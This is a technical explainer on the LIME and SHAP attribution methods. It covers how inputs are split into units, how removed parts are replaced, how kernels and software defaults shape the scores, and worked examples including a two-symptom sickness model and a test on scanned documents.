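# LIME and SHAP: scoring the parts of an input, choosing a threshold and showing the relevant part

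## What LIME and SHAP produce, and the steps from input to picture

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explain a single prediction of a trained machine-learning model. Both split the input into parts, such as words, table columns or patches of an image, and give each part a number that is positive if the part raised the model's output and negative if it lowered it. Software often shows only the parts with the largest numbers, so the user sees a few highlighted words, or a photograph with most of its area greyed out.

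Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, and Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP builds on a method that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's gains fairly among its members. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, treated the parts of an input as the members and the change in a classifier's prediction as the gain. Their 2009 version required retraining the model for every combination of parts, but the 2010 method uses the existing model and estimates the shares by sampling. Lundberg and Lee (2016) extended this work in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* and noticed that LIME's explanations have the same mathematical form, which led to SHAP. Knab,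 Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, counted 21,343 papers that had cited the original LIME article by January 2025, and *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) still describes LIME as widely adopted.

### What a classifier computes

A classifier maps an input to a list of numbers, one for each label it can assign. Štrumbelj and Kononenko note that in practice the list is usually either a 1 for the chosen label and 0 for all the others, or a set of probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts this mapping to fit labelled examples.

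Ribeiro and colleagues gave a photograph of an acoustic guitar and a Labrador to Google's Inception network, an image classifier. The network's three highest probabilities were 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador". These probabilities don't show which area of the photograph raised the probability of "electric guitar", and a longer list of them wouldn't either.

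High accuracy doesn't show why a classifier makes its predictions either. The same researchers trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it labelled 94% of held-out messages correctly. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were labelled "Atheism". When the researchers tested the classifier on equal numbers of websites about the two subjects, it got 57.3% right, not much better than guessing.

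In some models, such as a small decision tree or a short weighted sum of familiar quantities, a person can read the reasons for an output directly from the model. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) calls such models intrinsically interpretable. Anyone with access to a deep neural network can print every intermediate number, but those numbers have no obvious meaning, and in practice an observer can only make sense of the outputs before and after a change to the input.

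LIME and SHAP give post-hoc explanations, which are computed after a model has been trained and don't change it. The explanations are also local, meaning that each one covers a single prediction, such as why a bank's model rejected a particular loan, rather than the model's behavior over all possible inputs. This matters because, as Ribeiro and colleagues point out, a feature that is important to a model overall may be unimportant near a particular input, and vice versa.

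Finally, both methods are model-agnostic. They only need to feed inputs to a model and read its outputs, so the same procedure works for a neural network, a random forest or a model behind a company's interface. Štrumbelj and Kononenko argued that this is practical because an organisation that replaces its model with a better one of another type usually has to replace a model-specific explanation method too, and users must then learn the new method. A general method also allows different models to be compared on the same input. SHAP has faster versions that use the structure of particular types of model, but the general version works without it.

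### Units, removal and the additive form

A unit is a part of the input that gets one score. Units can differ from the items the model processes. For example, a text model may work on word embeddings, which are long lists of numbers standing for words, while the explanation uses the words themselves. An image model takes three colour values for every pixel, but a score for each pixel would give the user too much to read, so the usual unit for images is the superpixel, a patch of neighbouring, similar pixels.

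Both methods estimate how much a unit matters by running the model without it. Most models cannot take an input with a gap, so removing a unit means replacing it with a stand-in value. For images, LIME paints the patch grey. SHAP in its general form averages the model's output over stand-ins drawn from a set of other examples, called the background data. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 existing explanation methods that simulate removal and shows that three choices define each one: how it removes features, which behaviour of the model it examines, and how it summarises each feature's effect. LIME and SHAP both examine the prediction itself, but they remove features and summarise their effects differently.

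The relevance score, also called an attribution, is the signed number that a unit receives for one prediction. The starting point for the scores is the base value, which is the model's output, or its average output, when every unit is removed. Štrumbelj and Kononenko open with an example that applies a simple probabilistic model to the Titanic's passenger list. Without any information about a passenger, the model gives a 32% chance of survival. For one passenger, it predicts 67%. Only being female raises her predicted chance of survival; travelling third class lowers it, and being an adult lowers it slightly. The 32% serves as the base value, and the contributions account for the change from 32% to 67%.

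Lundberg and Lee wrote down the form that LIME and SHAP share:

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i$$

Here M is the number of units, and z' is a list of M zeros and ones that describes one version of the input. Unit i keeps its original content if z'ᵢ = 1, and a stand-in replaces that content if z'ᵢ = 0. φᵢ is the relevance score of unit i, and φ₀ is the constant the sum starts from, which is the base value in SHAP. g is a surrogate, a simple model that approximates the trained model f near one input.

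Suppose a film review has two units, the words "brilliant" and "slow", with invented values of φ₀ = 0.5, a score of +0.4 for "brilliant" and −0.2 for "slow". With both words present, g gives 0.7. With "slow" removed it gives 0.9, and with both removed, 0.5. Each word adds the same amount to g whichever other words are present. This need not be true of the trained model f, so its outputs for the four combinations of words might not fit the pattern.

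The two methods also differ in how closely g has to match f. SHAP requires an exact match on the full input, so the base value and the scores add up to the model's output. LIME finds its scores by a weighted regression over many altered copies of the input, and the sum can differ from the output. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote their formula without a constant; φ₀ comes from Lundberg and Lee's more general version.

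### From the input to the picture

Knab and colleagues divide LIME into four stages, the last of which covers everything about presentation. For a picture that shows only part of the input it is better to separate the selection from the drawing, and to add a test at the end. The same steps then describe both LIME and SHAP:

1. Divide the input into units.
2. Remove units in many different combinations, and record the model's output for each altered copy.
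3. Compute a relevance score for each unit from those outputs.
4. Cut the scores with a threshold, the rule that decides which units to show. The result is a mask, a yes-or-no map of the input.
5. Draw the mask, or the scores that survived the cut, on the input.
6. Test whether the displayed units carry the prediction.

Each step involves a choice, and a different choice can change the picture even if the model and the input stay the same. For example, if the division puts an animal's feet and the snow under them in one patch, the two share a single score, and no later step can separate them.

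The value that replaces a removed part can change the scores greatly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a result for integrated gradients, a related scoring method that measures an input against a chosen reference input. For the same model and input, switching from a reference of all zeros to one of average values can flip the sign of most features' scores. The paper considers this a defect only when a researcher fails to state the reference or presents the scores as the only correct ones. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which deals with networks that model physical fields such as heat, similarly argues that using a different stand-in means asking a different question, and that the resulting maps need not be correlated. According to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), tables rarely have a neutral value, so the choice between zero, the mean and the median is a substantive one.

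The scoring step adds its own variation, partly because there are too many combinations of units to try them all. An image with 50 superpixels has 2⁵⁰, about a million billion. According to *RelShap* (2026), implementations of SHAP typically sample both the combinations and the background examples. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports that repeated runs with different background data can produce different explanations of the same prediction. LIME also draws random samples, and it needs a kernel, the rule that sets how much each altered copy counts in the regression. In 2016, Lundberg and Lee compared LIME's kernel with their own on a decision tree with ten features, and some estimated effects switched between "for" and "against" the prediction.

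Thresholds are often set by convention. Ribeiro and colleagues limited their image explanations to ten superpixels and, in one experiment with human subjects, their text explanations to six words. These limits reflect how much a reader can take in rather than the scores. The same scores would also look quite different under different drawing conventions. Ribeiro and colleagues kept the patches that favoured a class and greyed out the rest, whereas an example in Knab and colleagues colours favourable patches green and unfavourable ones red.

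The test measures faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model does, rather than what people find plausible. It does not change a finished picture, but someone can use it to choose among several candidates. The candidates may also score about the same. *OperatorSHAP* reports that, on two physical problems, the choice between a zero and an average stand-in made no meaningful difference to measured faithfulness.

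### A two-symptom example

Real models have too many units to follow by hand, but Lundberg and Lee devised a very small model for an experiment in which they asked people to divide the credit for an output among the inputs. The model computes a "sickness score" from two symptoms, fever and cough. Each symptom is a unit, and removing it means giving the model an input without that symptom.

| Fever | Cough | Sickness score |
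|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 |
| yes | no | 5 |
| no | yes | 5 |
| yes | yes | 2 |

The input to explain is the patient in the last row, who has both symptoms and a score of 2. Two units have only four combinations, and the table shows the model's output for all of them, so no sampling is needed.

### Three questions about the picture

People who look at a highlighted part of an input may want to know different things. One is which parts the output depends on, meaning that changing them would change the output. Another is which parts are enough for the model to give the same prediction when stand-ins replace everything else.

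These two questions can have different answers even in a trivial case. Štrumbelj and Kononenko consider the logical expression "1 OR 1", which is true if at least one of its two values is 1. Either value is enough to make the expression true, so hiding one doesn't change the result, and neither would appear to matter under a method that hides one value at a time. They use this example to argue that an explanation method has to look at combinations of parts. The example also shows how an answer about dependence can mislead someone who wanted to know about sufficiency.

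Covert and colleagues distinguish methods that give every feature a score from methods that search directly for a small set of features that keeps the model's output high. LIME and SHAP are scoring methods. Once someone applies a threshold to their scores, though, a viewer can't tell from the picture whether it came from scoring or from a direct search.

The remaining question is how the model reached its output. Mucsányi and colleagues use "how" for both the cues on which a system bases a prediction and its reasoning about them. The cues are in the input, while the reasoning takes place inside the model, so it helps to separate them. One program could compute the sickness score by storing the table's four rows and looking up the right one. Another could use a formula that gives 5 when exactly one symptom is present, 2 when both are, and 0 otherwise. Asking how the model arrived at 2 for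 this patient partly means asking which of these programs is running.

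## Choosing the parts of the input and how to remove them

Before LIME or SHAP can run, someone has to decide what counts as a part of the input and what replaces a part when it is removed. Many users never notice these decisions because the software has defaults for both, but only the parts defined at this stage can receive a score.

Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate the limit with a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the whole photograph, so the presence or absence of particular patches cannot explain the prediction. LIME would still compute a score for every patch, and software would highlight the patches with the largest scores. A user would then look for something old-fashioned in those patches. The cause would be easy to find with a different kind of unit, such as the colour tone of the whole image, which a program can remove by converting the photograph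 to black and white.

### Columns, words and superpixels

In a table, the obvious unit is the column, but a single fact, such as a person's home state, may be encoded as fifty yes-or-no columns. Scoring those columns separately splits the fact into fifty units. By default, LIME groups the values of continuous columns into ranges, so the unit may be "aged 30 to 40" rather than an exact age.

For text, LIME's default unit is a distinct word. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the method as building a small dictionary of the words in the text and giving each entry one score. If "not" occurs twice in a review, LIME removes both occurrences together and gives them one score, even if only one of them matters. These units also can't represent word order. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same words, so a model that tells them apart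 is in the same position as the sepia model. Another option is to use tokens, the pieces into which a language model splits its input, but a token may be a fragment of a word that means little to a reader.

A program must divide an image into parts. LIME's default is quickshift, which describes each pixel by five numbers, three for its colour and two for its position. It finds places in this five-dimensional space where pixels lie close together and groups the pixels around each place into a superpixel. SLIC (Simple Linear Iterative Clustering) uses the same five numbers but starts with a chosen number of centres. It assigns each pixel to the nearest centre, recalculates each centre from its assigned pixels, and repeats both steps until the superpixels settle. Neither program uses the trained model or any information about objects.

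Patches of similar colour often follow the outlines of objects, but not always. According to *LIMEcraft* (2021), the division fails when the image is noisy or one object partly covers another, and noise can change the patch sizes so much that LIME marks different areas as relevant. *LIMEcraft* lets people draw the patches by hand, which makes sense for a doctor who knows where a skin lesion ends, but the doctor's idea of what could matter then limits what the explanation can show. Other programs may suit a task better than quickshift, the default. In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019), which used biological images, the alternatives used fewer patches for irrelevant areas. A program that makes very small, even patches gave the best results, but according to the study it would probably do worse on large, uneven features.

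### How the division limits the detail

A picture built from superpixels normally can't show anything smaller than one superpixel. Zhou, Johnston and Bent (2026), in *Det-LIME*, had this problem with drone photographs of harbor seals, where one coarse superpixel can cover several small animals and blur the evidence for each.

Smaller patches allow more detail but need more altered copies of the image. Sakowicz (2022), in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, studied this in RISE, a related method that hides random cells of a grid and averages the results. Grids with fewer than about six cells per side gave coarse maps, and grids with more than twelve gave noisy maps unless RISE used over 10,000 altered copies.

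Small patches can also cut a feature into pieces that only work together. Garreau and Mardaoui analysed a simple detector f that outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright and 0 otherwise. Suppose the shape extends over p patches, the stand-in is black, and each altered copy keeps each patch with probability 1/2. If all copies count equally, then with enough of them LIME's score for patch j approaches

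$$\beta_j = 2\left(\mathbb{E}[f \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f]\right)$$

where 𝔼 means the average over altered copies and zⱼ = 1 means that the copy keeps patch j. The detector outputs 1 only when all p patches are present. This happens in 1/2ᵖ of all copies and in 1/2ᵖ⁻¹ of the copies that keep patch j, so the score is

$$\beta_j = 2\left(\frac{1}{2^{p-1}} - \frac{1}{2^p}\right) = \frac{1}{2^{p-1}}$$

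A shape that fits inside one patch therefore gives that patch a score of 1. If the same shape extends over four patches, each gets 1/8, for a total of only 1/2. Garreau and Mardaoui's experiments on handwritten digits, with 1,000 altered copies each, agreed with the prediction. A user who shows only patches that score above 0.2 would see the shape if it fits inside one patch but nothing if it extends over four, although the detector and the image are the same.

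How an image is divided can matter more than the choice between LIME and SHAP. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based XAI Method*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) tested over 300 combinations of settings on 1,000 photographs and three image classifiers. They hid pixels in order of score, once starting from the lowest and once from the highest, and measured the gap between the classifier's outputs. A larger gap is better. With a 7-by-7 grid, the average gap was 15.0 percentage points for LIME and 14.6 for SHAP. With 49 SLIC patches instead, it was 17.4 for LIME and 17.5 for SHAP. Blending the scores of neighbouring patches, so that each pixel had its own score, raised these to 18.2 and 18.3. The researchers caution that nobody knows whether a larger gap makes a picture of the scores more useful to people.

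### A test on scanned documents

Scanned documents are a hard case for superpixels because they are made up of text blocks, columns and white space rather than areas of similar colour. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) tested LIME on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 greyscale scans in 16 categories. The researchers trained the image classifier ResNet-50 on 320,000 of the scans, then used LIME to explain its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, which look alike and which the classifier often confuses. LIME painted every removed unit black.

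The researchers compared quickshift and SLIC with boxes that a text-recognition program had drawn around the text. They also tried a plain 4-by-4 grid and several combinations in which the boxes stayed whole and a grid divided the rest of the page. They used four measures:

- Agreement is the average rank correlation between the scores from repeated runs with different random copies. A value of 1 means that every run ranked the units in the same order.
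- R² indicates how closely LIME's surrogate matches the classifier's outputs on the altered copies, with 1 for a perfect match.
- Insertion starts from a black page and restores the units from most to least important. A high value means that the classifier's output rises early.
- Deletion blacks out the units in the same order. A low value means that the output falls early.

| Division | Agreement | R² | Insertion | Deletion |
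|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4-by-4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes and one background unit | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes and 30-by-10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

The text boxes did better than both kinds of superpixel on every measure. But the 4-by-4 grid, which ignores the layout, had the highest agreement, and adding a fine grid to the text boxes lowered R² below quickshift's. Telnoff and colleagues found that agreement fell as the number of units grew, so part of the text boxes' advantage probably comes from having fewer scores to estimate. Using one unit for the entire background gave the highest R² in the study but the worst deletion score, so a surrogate can approximate the classifier comparatively well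 on random copies and still rank the units badly.

The way the image was divided also affected whether LIME exposed a known fault. Many documents in RVL-CDIP carry identification codes that reveal their category, and earlier research had found that classifiers often rely on them. In a check of 60 images, LIME with text boxes ranked the code first in 15. With SLIC patches, the code was among the five most important patches in only 5 of those 15 documents, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39. Telnoff and colleagues attribute this to SLIC patches that merge the small code with the background around it. The comparison includes only documents where the text boxes had succeeded, so it cannot show whether SLIC found codes that the boxes missed. But someone who looked only at the SLIC pictures would probably have overlooked the codes in those 10 documents.

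### What takes the place of a removed part

Once the units are fixed, the stand-in determines which question their scores answer.

| Input | Stand-in | Question behind the score |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Black, grey or another fixed colour | What if this area were a flat area of that colour? |
| Image | The patch's own mean colour | What if this area lost its detail but kept its average colour? |
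| Image | A blurred copy | What if only rough shapes and colours remained here? |
| Image | Generated fill | What if this area held something else that suits its surroundings? |
| Text | Deletion | What if the writer had left this word out? |
| Text | A mask or "unknown" token | What if there were a word here that the model could not identify? |
| Text | Other plausible words, averaged | How does this word compare with others that could stand here? |
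| Table | A mean or other typical value | How does this value compare with a typical one? |
| Table | Values sampled from data | How does this value compare with those of other cases? |

*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) describes all of these removal methods as averaging the model's output over a distribution of replacement values. With a fixed colour, the distribution has only one value.

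If a stand-in resembles the content it replaces, the score can't show how much the model relies on that content. Replacing a black patch with black leaves the image unchanged, so the patch scores about zero however much the model depends on it. This happens in practice with brain scans, which often contain black areas. LIME's default of filling each superpixel with its own mean colour has a similar weakness. Quickshift groups pixels of similar colour, so for a plain patch the mean may be almost the same as the original.

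The same problem occurs in tables. If the stand-in for income is the mean, an applicant with exactly average income gets a score of zero for income, even if the bank's model depends heavily on it. For a yes-or-no column, the mean might be 0.3, a value that no real row contains. Sampling avoids this, but the scores also depend on the sampling rule. According to Covert and colleagues, LIME replaces a category with a different one, whereas KernelSHAP, the general version of SHAP, draws from the data as they are. In the Titanic example, LIME would always replace "female" with "male". KernelSHAP would sometimes draw "female" again, which tends to make the measured effect smaller. KernelSHAP also draws values for the removed columns together, which preserves the links among them. Whether those values should also fit the remaining columns is a separate dispute about SHAP.

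Deleting a word from a text can have different effects depending on the word. Deleting "not" from "The film was not good" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, while deleting "good" leaves the sentence incomplete. Deletion also shifts the positions of later words, which can change how a language model processes them. Replacing the word with a mask token keeps the positions, but that token may never have appeared in the model's training data for the task.

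### The objection from unfamiliar inputs

A classifier trained on ordinary photographs isn't trained to handle images with parts greyed out. If its output falls when part of an image is replaced with grey, the hidden part may have been important, or the grey itself may have affected the output. *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (2020) describes a case in which hiding an unimportant background lowered the output because the altered image was unfamiliar to the classifier.

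Masking can also push predictions in a consistent direction. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe a classifier that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, but changed its answer to "healthy" when they blacked out only patches away from the tumour. Across many scans, masking moved predictions towards "healthy" even when they left the central patches, where tumours were most likely, unmasked. LIME and SHAP would compute their scores from these distorted outputs.

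Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that people expect a score to reflect what the model learned from its data. On inputs unlike that data, the output may instead depend on the random numbers used to start training or on technical settings. They think the usual form of the objection, that nobody can tell whether the output changed because information disappeared or because the input became strange, is too weak. For a particular trained model, they argue, this ambiguity doesn't exist because the replacement caused the change.

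They illustrate this with a language model trained to judge single words as positive or negative. To explain its judgement of a word, a method replaces the word with a mask token. Every explanation then depends on the model's output for the mask token alone, which never appeared in that training. The model can't have learned a sensible output for it from the training data, so two models that learned the same judgements might get quite different scores. This version of the objection is more convincing because it is compatible with the scores being real measurements and concerns only how people interpret them.

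One solution is to train the classifier on altered inputs as well as ordinary ones. Hase and colleagues did this with text classifiers, using copies of the examples with most of their words removed. Accuracy fell by only 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets, and the classifiers became much more robust to missing words. Sridhar and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged and add a small linear correction to its outputs, which they fit so that predictions on masked inputs match those on intact ones. With either method, the scores describe the retrained or corrected model, so they only help if that is the model in use.

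### Realistic fill and its price

The other approach is to leave the model unchanged and make the altered copies look real. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) introduced LIME-G, which works like LIME except that an image-generating model fills in the removed patches.

Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, continued this work with a newer filling model, LaMa. They began with a photograph of a band-aid and tried eight rules for choosing a plain colour, including black, the mean of the patch, the mean of the image and the mean of the neighbouring patches. None of the eight explanations ranked the band-aid first, but the explanation from their own method, LILI, did. As a rough check, they measured how sensitive the classifier's output was to small changes in each pixel, which also pointed to the band-aid.

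However, LaMa could rebuild a removed object, because Quickshift often leaves a thin edge of the object outside its patch. In one photograph, LaMa painted three rose hips back into the gap where they had been. LILI therefore enlarges each gap by a few pixels before filling it. With this change, LaMa painted background in place of the rose hips.

Lindl and colleagues measured realism by comparing 10,000 real photographs with 50,000 altered copies, using a standard distance between the two sets of images. A lower score means more realistic copies. LILI scored 6.7, ordinary LIME 30.5 and LIME-G 56.5, so a generated fill can be less realistic than a plain colour.

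Lindl and colleagues then assessed the explanations for 100 images by cropping each image to a rectangle around its high-scoring patches. A smaller crop that the classifier still recognises gets a lower score, which is better. LILI averaged −1.82 with gaps enlarged by three pixels and −1.69 with eight, against −1.63 for LIME. These differences are modest, since the middle half of LILI's results spanned more than a point. Repeated runs of LILI also agreed slightly less than those of LIME (0.85 against 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), and each explanation took about 12 seconds, compared with 4 for LIME. The researchers suggest that agreement fell partly because the fill for one patch depends on which other patches are missing.

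Realistic fill also brings in the assumptions of the filling model. LaMa was trained on photographs of places and faces, so there is little reason to trust what it would paint into a chest X-ray. Even a good fill can hide a patch's importance. If a classifier recognises wolves by the snow around them and only one patch of snow is removed, a realistic fill will replace it with more snow, and the patch will score close to zero. A grey patch would look unnatural, but it would remove the snow. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023) also reports the view that removing a feature should break its connection with the remaining features, which a fill based on the surroundings doesn't do. For an important decision, it makes sense to compute the scores with both a plain and a realistic replacement, and to be cautious about a patch that matters under only one of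 them.

### What to record

"Explained with LIME" is not enough for another person to reproduce a picture. They also need:

- the version of the trained model, the class and type of output under explanation, and any resizing or other preparation of the input;
- the program that divided the input and its settings, along with the resulting map of units;
- for text, whether repeated words share a unit, and for tables, the ranges used for continuous columns;
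- the exact colour, token or value of the stand-in, or the data rows and sampling rule that supplied it;
- for generated fill, the name and version of the filling model and the number of pixels added around each gap;
- any smoothing of the patch edges or blending of scores between patches;
- the number of altered copies, the rule and random seed that produced them, and the version of the LIME or SHAP software.

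Saving a few of the altered copies is also useful, because anyone who opens the image can see that the rose hips reappeared, which a settings file would not show.

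## Computing relevance scores with LIME

LIME gets its scores by fitting a surrogate to the trained model's outputs on altered copies of the input. Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of an input x as

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here G is a family of simple models and f is the trained model's output for one label. L measures how badly a surrogate g approximates f near x, the kernel πₓ defines what counts as near, and Ω(g) penalises surrogates that are too complicated to read. In the paper and the standard software, G contains linear models, whose weights serve as the relevance scores, but it could instead contain decision trees, with depth as the measure of complexity. LIME fits a separate surrogate for each label, so the same patch of a photograph can count for "Labrador" and against "acoustic guitar".

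### The algorithm

1. Draw N altered copies of the input. For each copy, LIME randomly chooses how many units to keep and then which ones, and writes the choice as a list z′ of ones and zeros.
2. Run the trained model on every copy, with stand-ins in place of the removed units, and record the output f(z).
3. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance D from the original, π = exp(−D²/σ²).
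4. Choose at most K units, and find the surrogate g on those units that makes the weighted squared error as small as possible:

$$L(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

The width σ controls how quickly a copy's influence falls with its distance from the original. A copy at distance σ counts 0.37 times as much as the original, and a copy at distance 2σ only 0.02 times as much.

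The limit K comes from the penalty Ω, which is infinite for any surrogate with more than K nonzero weights. An exact search would have to fit a surrogate for every possible choice of units, and there are almost 16 million ways to choose 6 words from 50. Ribeiro and colleagues instead use a shortcut called K-LASSO, which is based on the Lasso, a form of regression that penalizes the sum of the absolute weights. Under a heavy penalty all the weights are zero, and as the penalty falls, units enter the surrogate one after another until there are K of them. The penalty also pulls their weights towards zero, so K-LASSO uses the Lasso only to select the units and then refits their weights by ordinary weighted least squares. A unit that the Lasso leaves out gets no score, but the trained model may still use it.

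The time LIME takes depends on the number of copies and the speed of the trained model, not on the size of the dataset. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees in under 3 seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 copies. Explaining one prediction of the Inception image network took about 10 minutes.

### Where the software departs from the paper

Published results that cite LIME usually use the software, which differs from the method in the 2016 paper in several ways. Garreau and Mardaoui describe the Python defaults for images, and *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes those for tables. *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Hvitfeldt, Pedersen and Benesty) documents a version for R.

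| | 2016 paper | Python | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | 5,000 in the timing example | 5,000 for tables, 1,000 for images | 5,000 for tables and text, 1,000 for images |
| Units kept in a copy of an image | A random number | Each with probability 1/2 | Each with probability 1/2 |
| Distance | Cosine for text, Euclidean for images | Cosine for images, Euclidean for tables | Gower for tables |
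| Fit | K-LASSO | Ridge regression if the user selects no units in advance | Ridge regression, adding units one at a time if K is 6 or less and otherwise taking the largest weights |

Ridge regression penalises the squares of the weights, which makes them smaller but rarely exactly zero, so every unit gets a score. The default penalty is weak, and its effect is negligible with thousands of copies. Garreau and von Luxburg had to make the penalty 1,000 times stronger before the weights visibly shrank.

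The change in sampling matters more. Suppose an image has 50 superpixels and the software keeps each with probability 1/2. About 97% of the copies then keep between 18 and 32 patches, and a copy that keeps more than 40 turns up about 3 times in a million. A run of 1,000 copies will therefore almost never include one that looks much like the original photograph. Garreau and Mardaoui give the default weight of a copy with s of its d patches removed as

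$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{\big(1 - \sqrt{1 - s/d}\,\big)^2}{2\nu^2}\right), \qquad \nu = 0.25$$

where ν is the width in a version of the kernel with an extra factor of 2. With 50 patches, the weight is 0.73 for a copy with 18 removed, 0.50 for one with 25 removed and 0.28 for one with 32 removed. The kernel favours the more complete copies, but all of them are a long way from the image that LIME is supposed to explain.

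In the R version, the kernel width has no effect under the default settings for tables. Hvitfeldt and colleagues note that the package uses it only if the user replaces the Gower distance with another. Someone who tries several widths to see whether an explanation is stable could easily get the same kernel every time.

### Table columns

By default, the Python software splits each continuous column into four ranges, each holding a quarter of the example data. To make an altered copy, it picks one of the four ranges at random for each column and draws a value from a bell curve cut off at the ends of that range. A column's entry in z′ is 1 if the new value falls in the same range as the original value, and 0 otherwise.

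A 1 therefore means that the column's value stayed in the same range, even if the value itself changed. If an applicant earns 31,000 and the range runs from 28,000 to 40,000, a copy with an income of 39,000 counts as unchanged and one with 27,900 counts as changed. Garreau and von Luxburg show that, apart from sampling noise, the scores depend only on the ranges that the input falls into. Two applicants in the same ranges get the same explanation even if the model approves one and rejects the other, while a small change that moves a value into another range can produce a completely different explanation. The software also draws each column separately, so it can combine values that never occur together in the data.

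These copies are not very local either. With ten columns, only about one copy in a million falls in the same range as the input on all ten. The kernel does little to correct this. At the default width, which Garreau and von Luxburg give as √(0.75d) for d columns, a copy that differs from the input in every column still counts 0.51 times as much as one that differs in none.

### The sickness score under different kernels

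The two-symptom model shows how much the kernel width σ can matter. It gives 2 for fever and cough together, 5 for either alone and 0 for neither. Suppose LIME uses each of the four combinations once, with no penalty and a free constant φ₀. Let D² be the number of removed symptoms and let t = exp(−1/σ²), which is close to 0 for a narrow kernel and close to 1 for a wide one. The full input has weight 1, each input with one symptom has weight t, and the empty input has weight t².

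The model treats the symptoms alike, so both get the same score φ, and LIME has to minimise

$$(2 - \phi_0 - 2\phi)^2 + 2t\,(5 - \phi_0 - \phi)^2 + t^2\phi_0^2$$

Setting the derivatives with respect to φ₀ and φ to zero gives two equations:

$$(1+t)^2\phi_0 + 2(1+t)\phi = 2 + 10t$$

$$(1+t)\phi_0 + (2+t)\phi = 2 + 5t$$

Multiplying the lower equation by (1 + t) and subtracting the upper one leaves t(1 + t)φ = 5t² − 3t, so

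$$\phi = \frac{5t - 3}{1 + t}, \qquad \phi_0 = \frac{8}{(1+t)^2}$$

The table gives the result for several widths, with R² as the share of the weighted variation in the outputs that the surrogate reproduces.

| t | σ | Score of each symptom | Surrogate's output for the patient (true value 2) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | +1 | 4 | 0.11 |
| 0.6 | 1.40 | 0 | 3.13 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | −1/3 | 2.89 | 0.02 |
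| 0.1 | 0.66 | −2.27 | 2.07 | 0.66 |
| 0.01 | 0.47 | −2.92 | 2.00 | 0.96 |

As t approaches 0, the score approaches −3. The model, the patient and the altered copies are the same in every row, so the kernel width alone determines whether fever counts for sickness, against it or not at all.

Fever's score can change sign with the kernel width because the formula takes a weighted average of two opposite effects. Fever raises the model's output by 5 if the patient has no cough, and lowers it by 3 if the patient has one. The first effect has weight t and the second has weight 1. With a narrow kernel, t is small, so the score mostly reflects the effect of fever for this patient, who has a cough. With a wide kernel, t is close to 1, so the two effects count almost equally. Both scores describe the model correctly, but a picture that shows fever in green or red doesn't show which kernel width was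 used.

In practice, the width is often the software's default, but two papers by the same researchers disagree on what that default is. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* gives it as √(0.75d), while the earlier *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) gives it as 0.75d. Here d is 2, so each symptom would score about +0.34 with the first width and about +0.56 with the second. It is safer to read the width from the installed version and report it than to rely on the documentation.

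### What the scores converge to

With enough copies, random variation fades and the scores settle on fixed values. Garreau and his co-authors derived formulas for these values for tables, images and text. If the kernel is very wide, the formula for tables reduces to the one already given for image patches, which can also be written as a difference between two averages:

$$\beta_j = \mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{unit } j \text{ kept}] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{unit } j \text{ removed}]$$

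For tabular data, "kept" means that the value stays in its original range. The average output is 3.5 with fever and 2.5 without it, and the difference matches the +1 in the top row of the table.

Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the limit value is zero for a column the model doesn't use, and that a small change to the model's outputs can only cause a limited change in the limit values. The limit values are also additive, which means that if a model's output is the sum of other models' outputs, its scores are the sums of their scores. For example, a random forest averages the outputs of many trees, so LIME's scores for the forest are the averages of its scores for the trees. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives the same property for words. However, Garreau and von Luxburg found artefacts that could mislead a user when a model divides the inputs into boxes and gives one output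 per box, as decision trees do.

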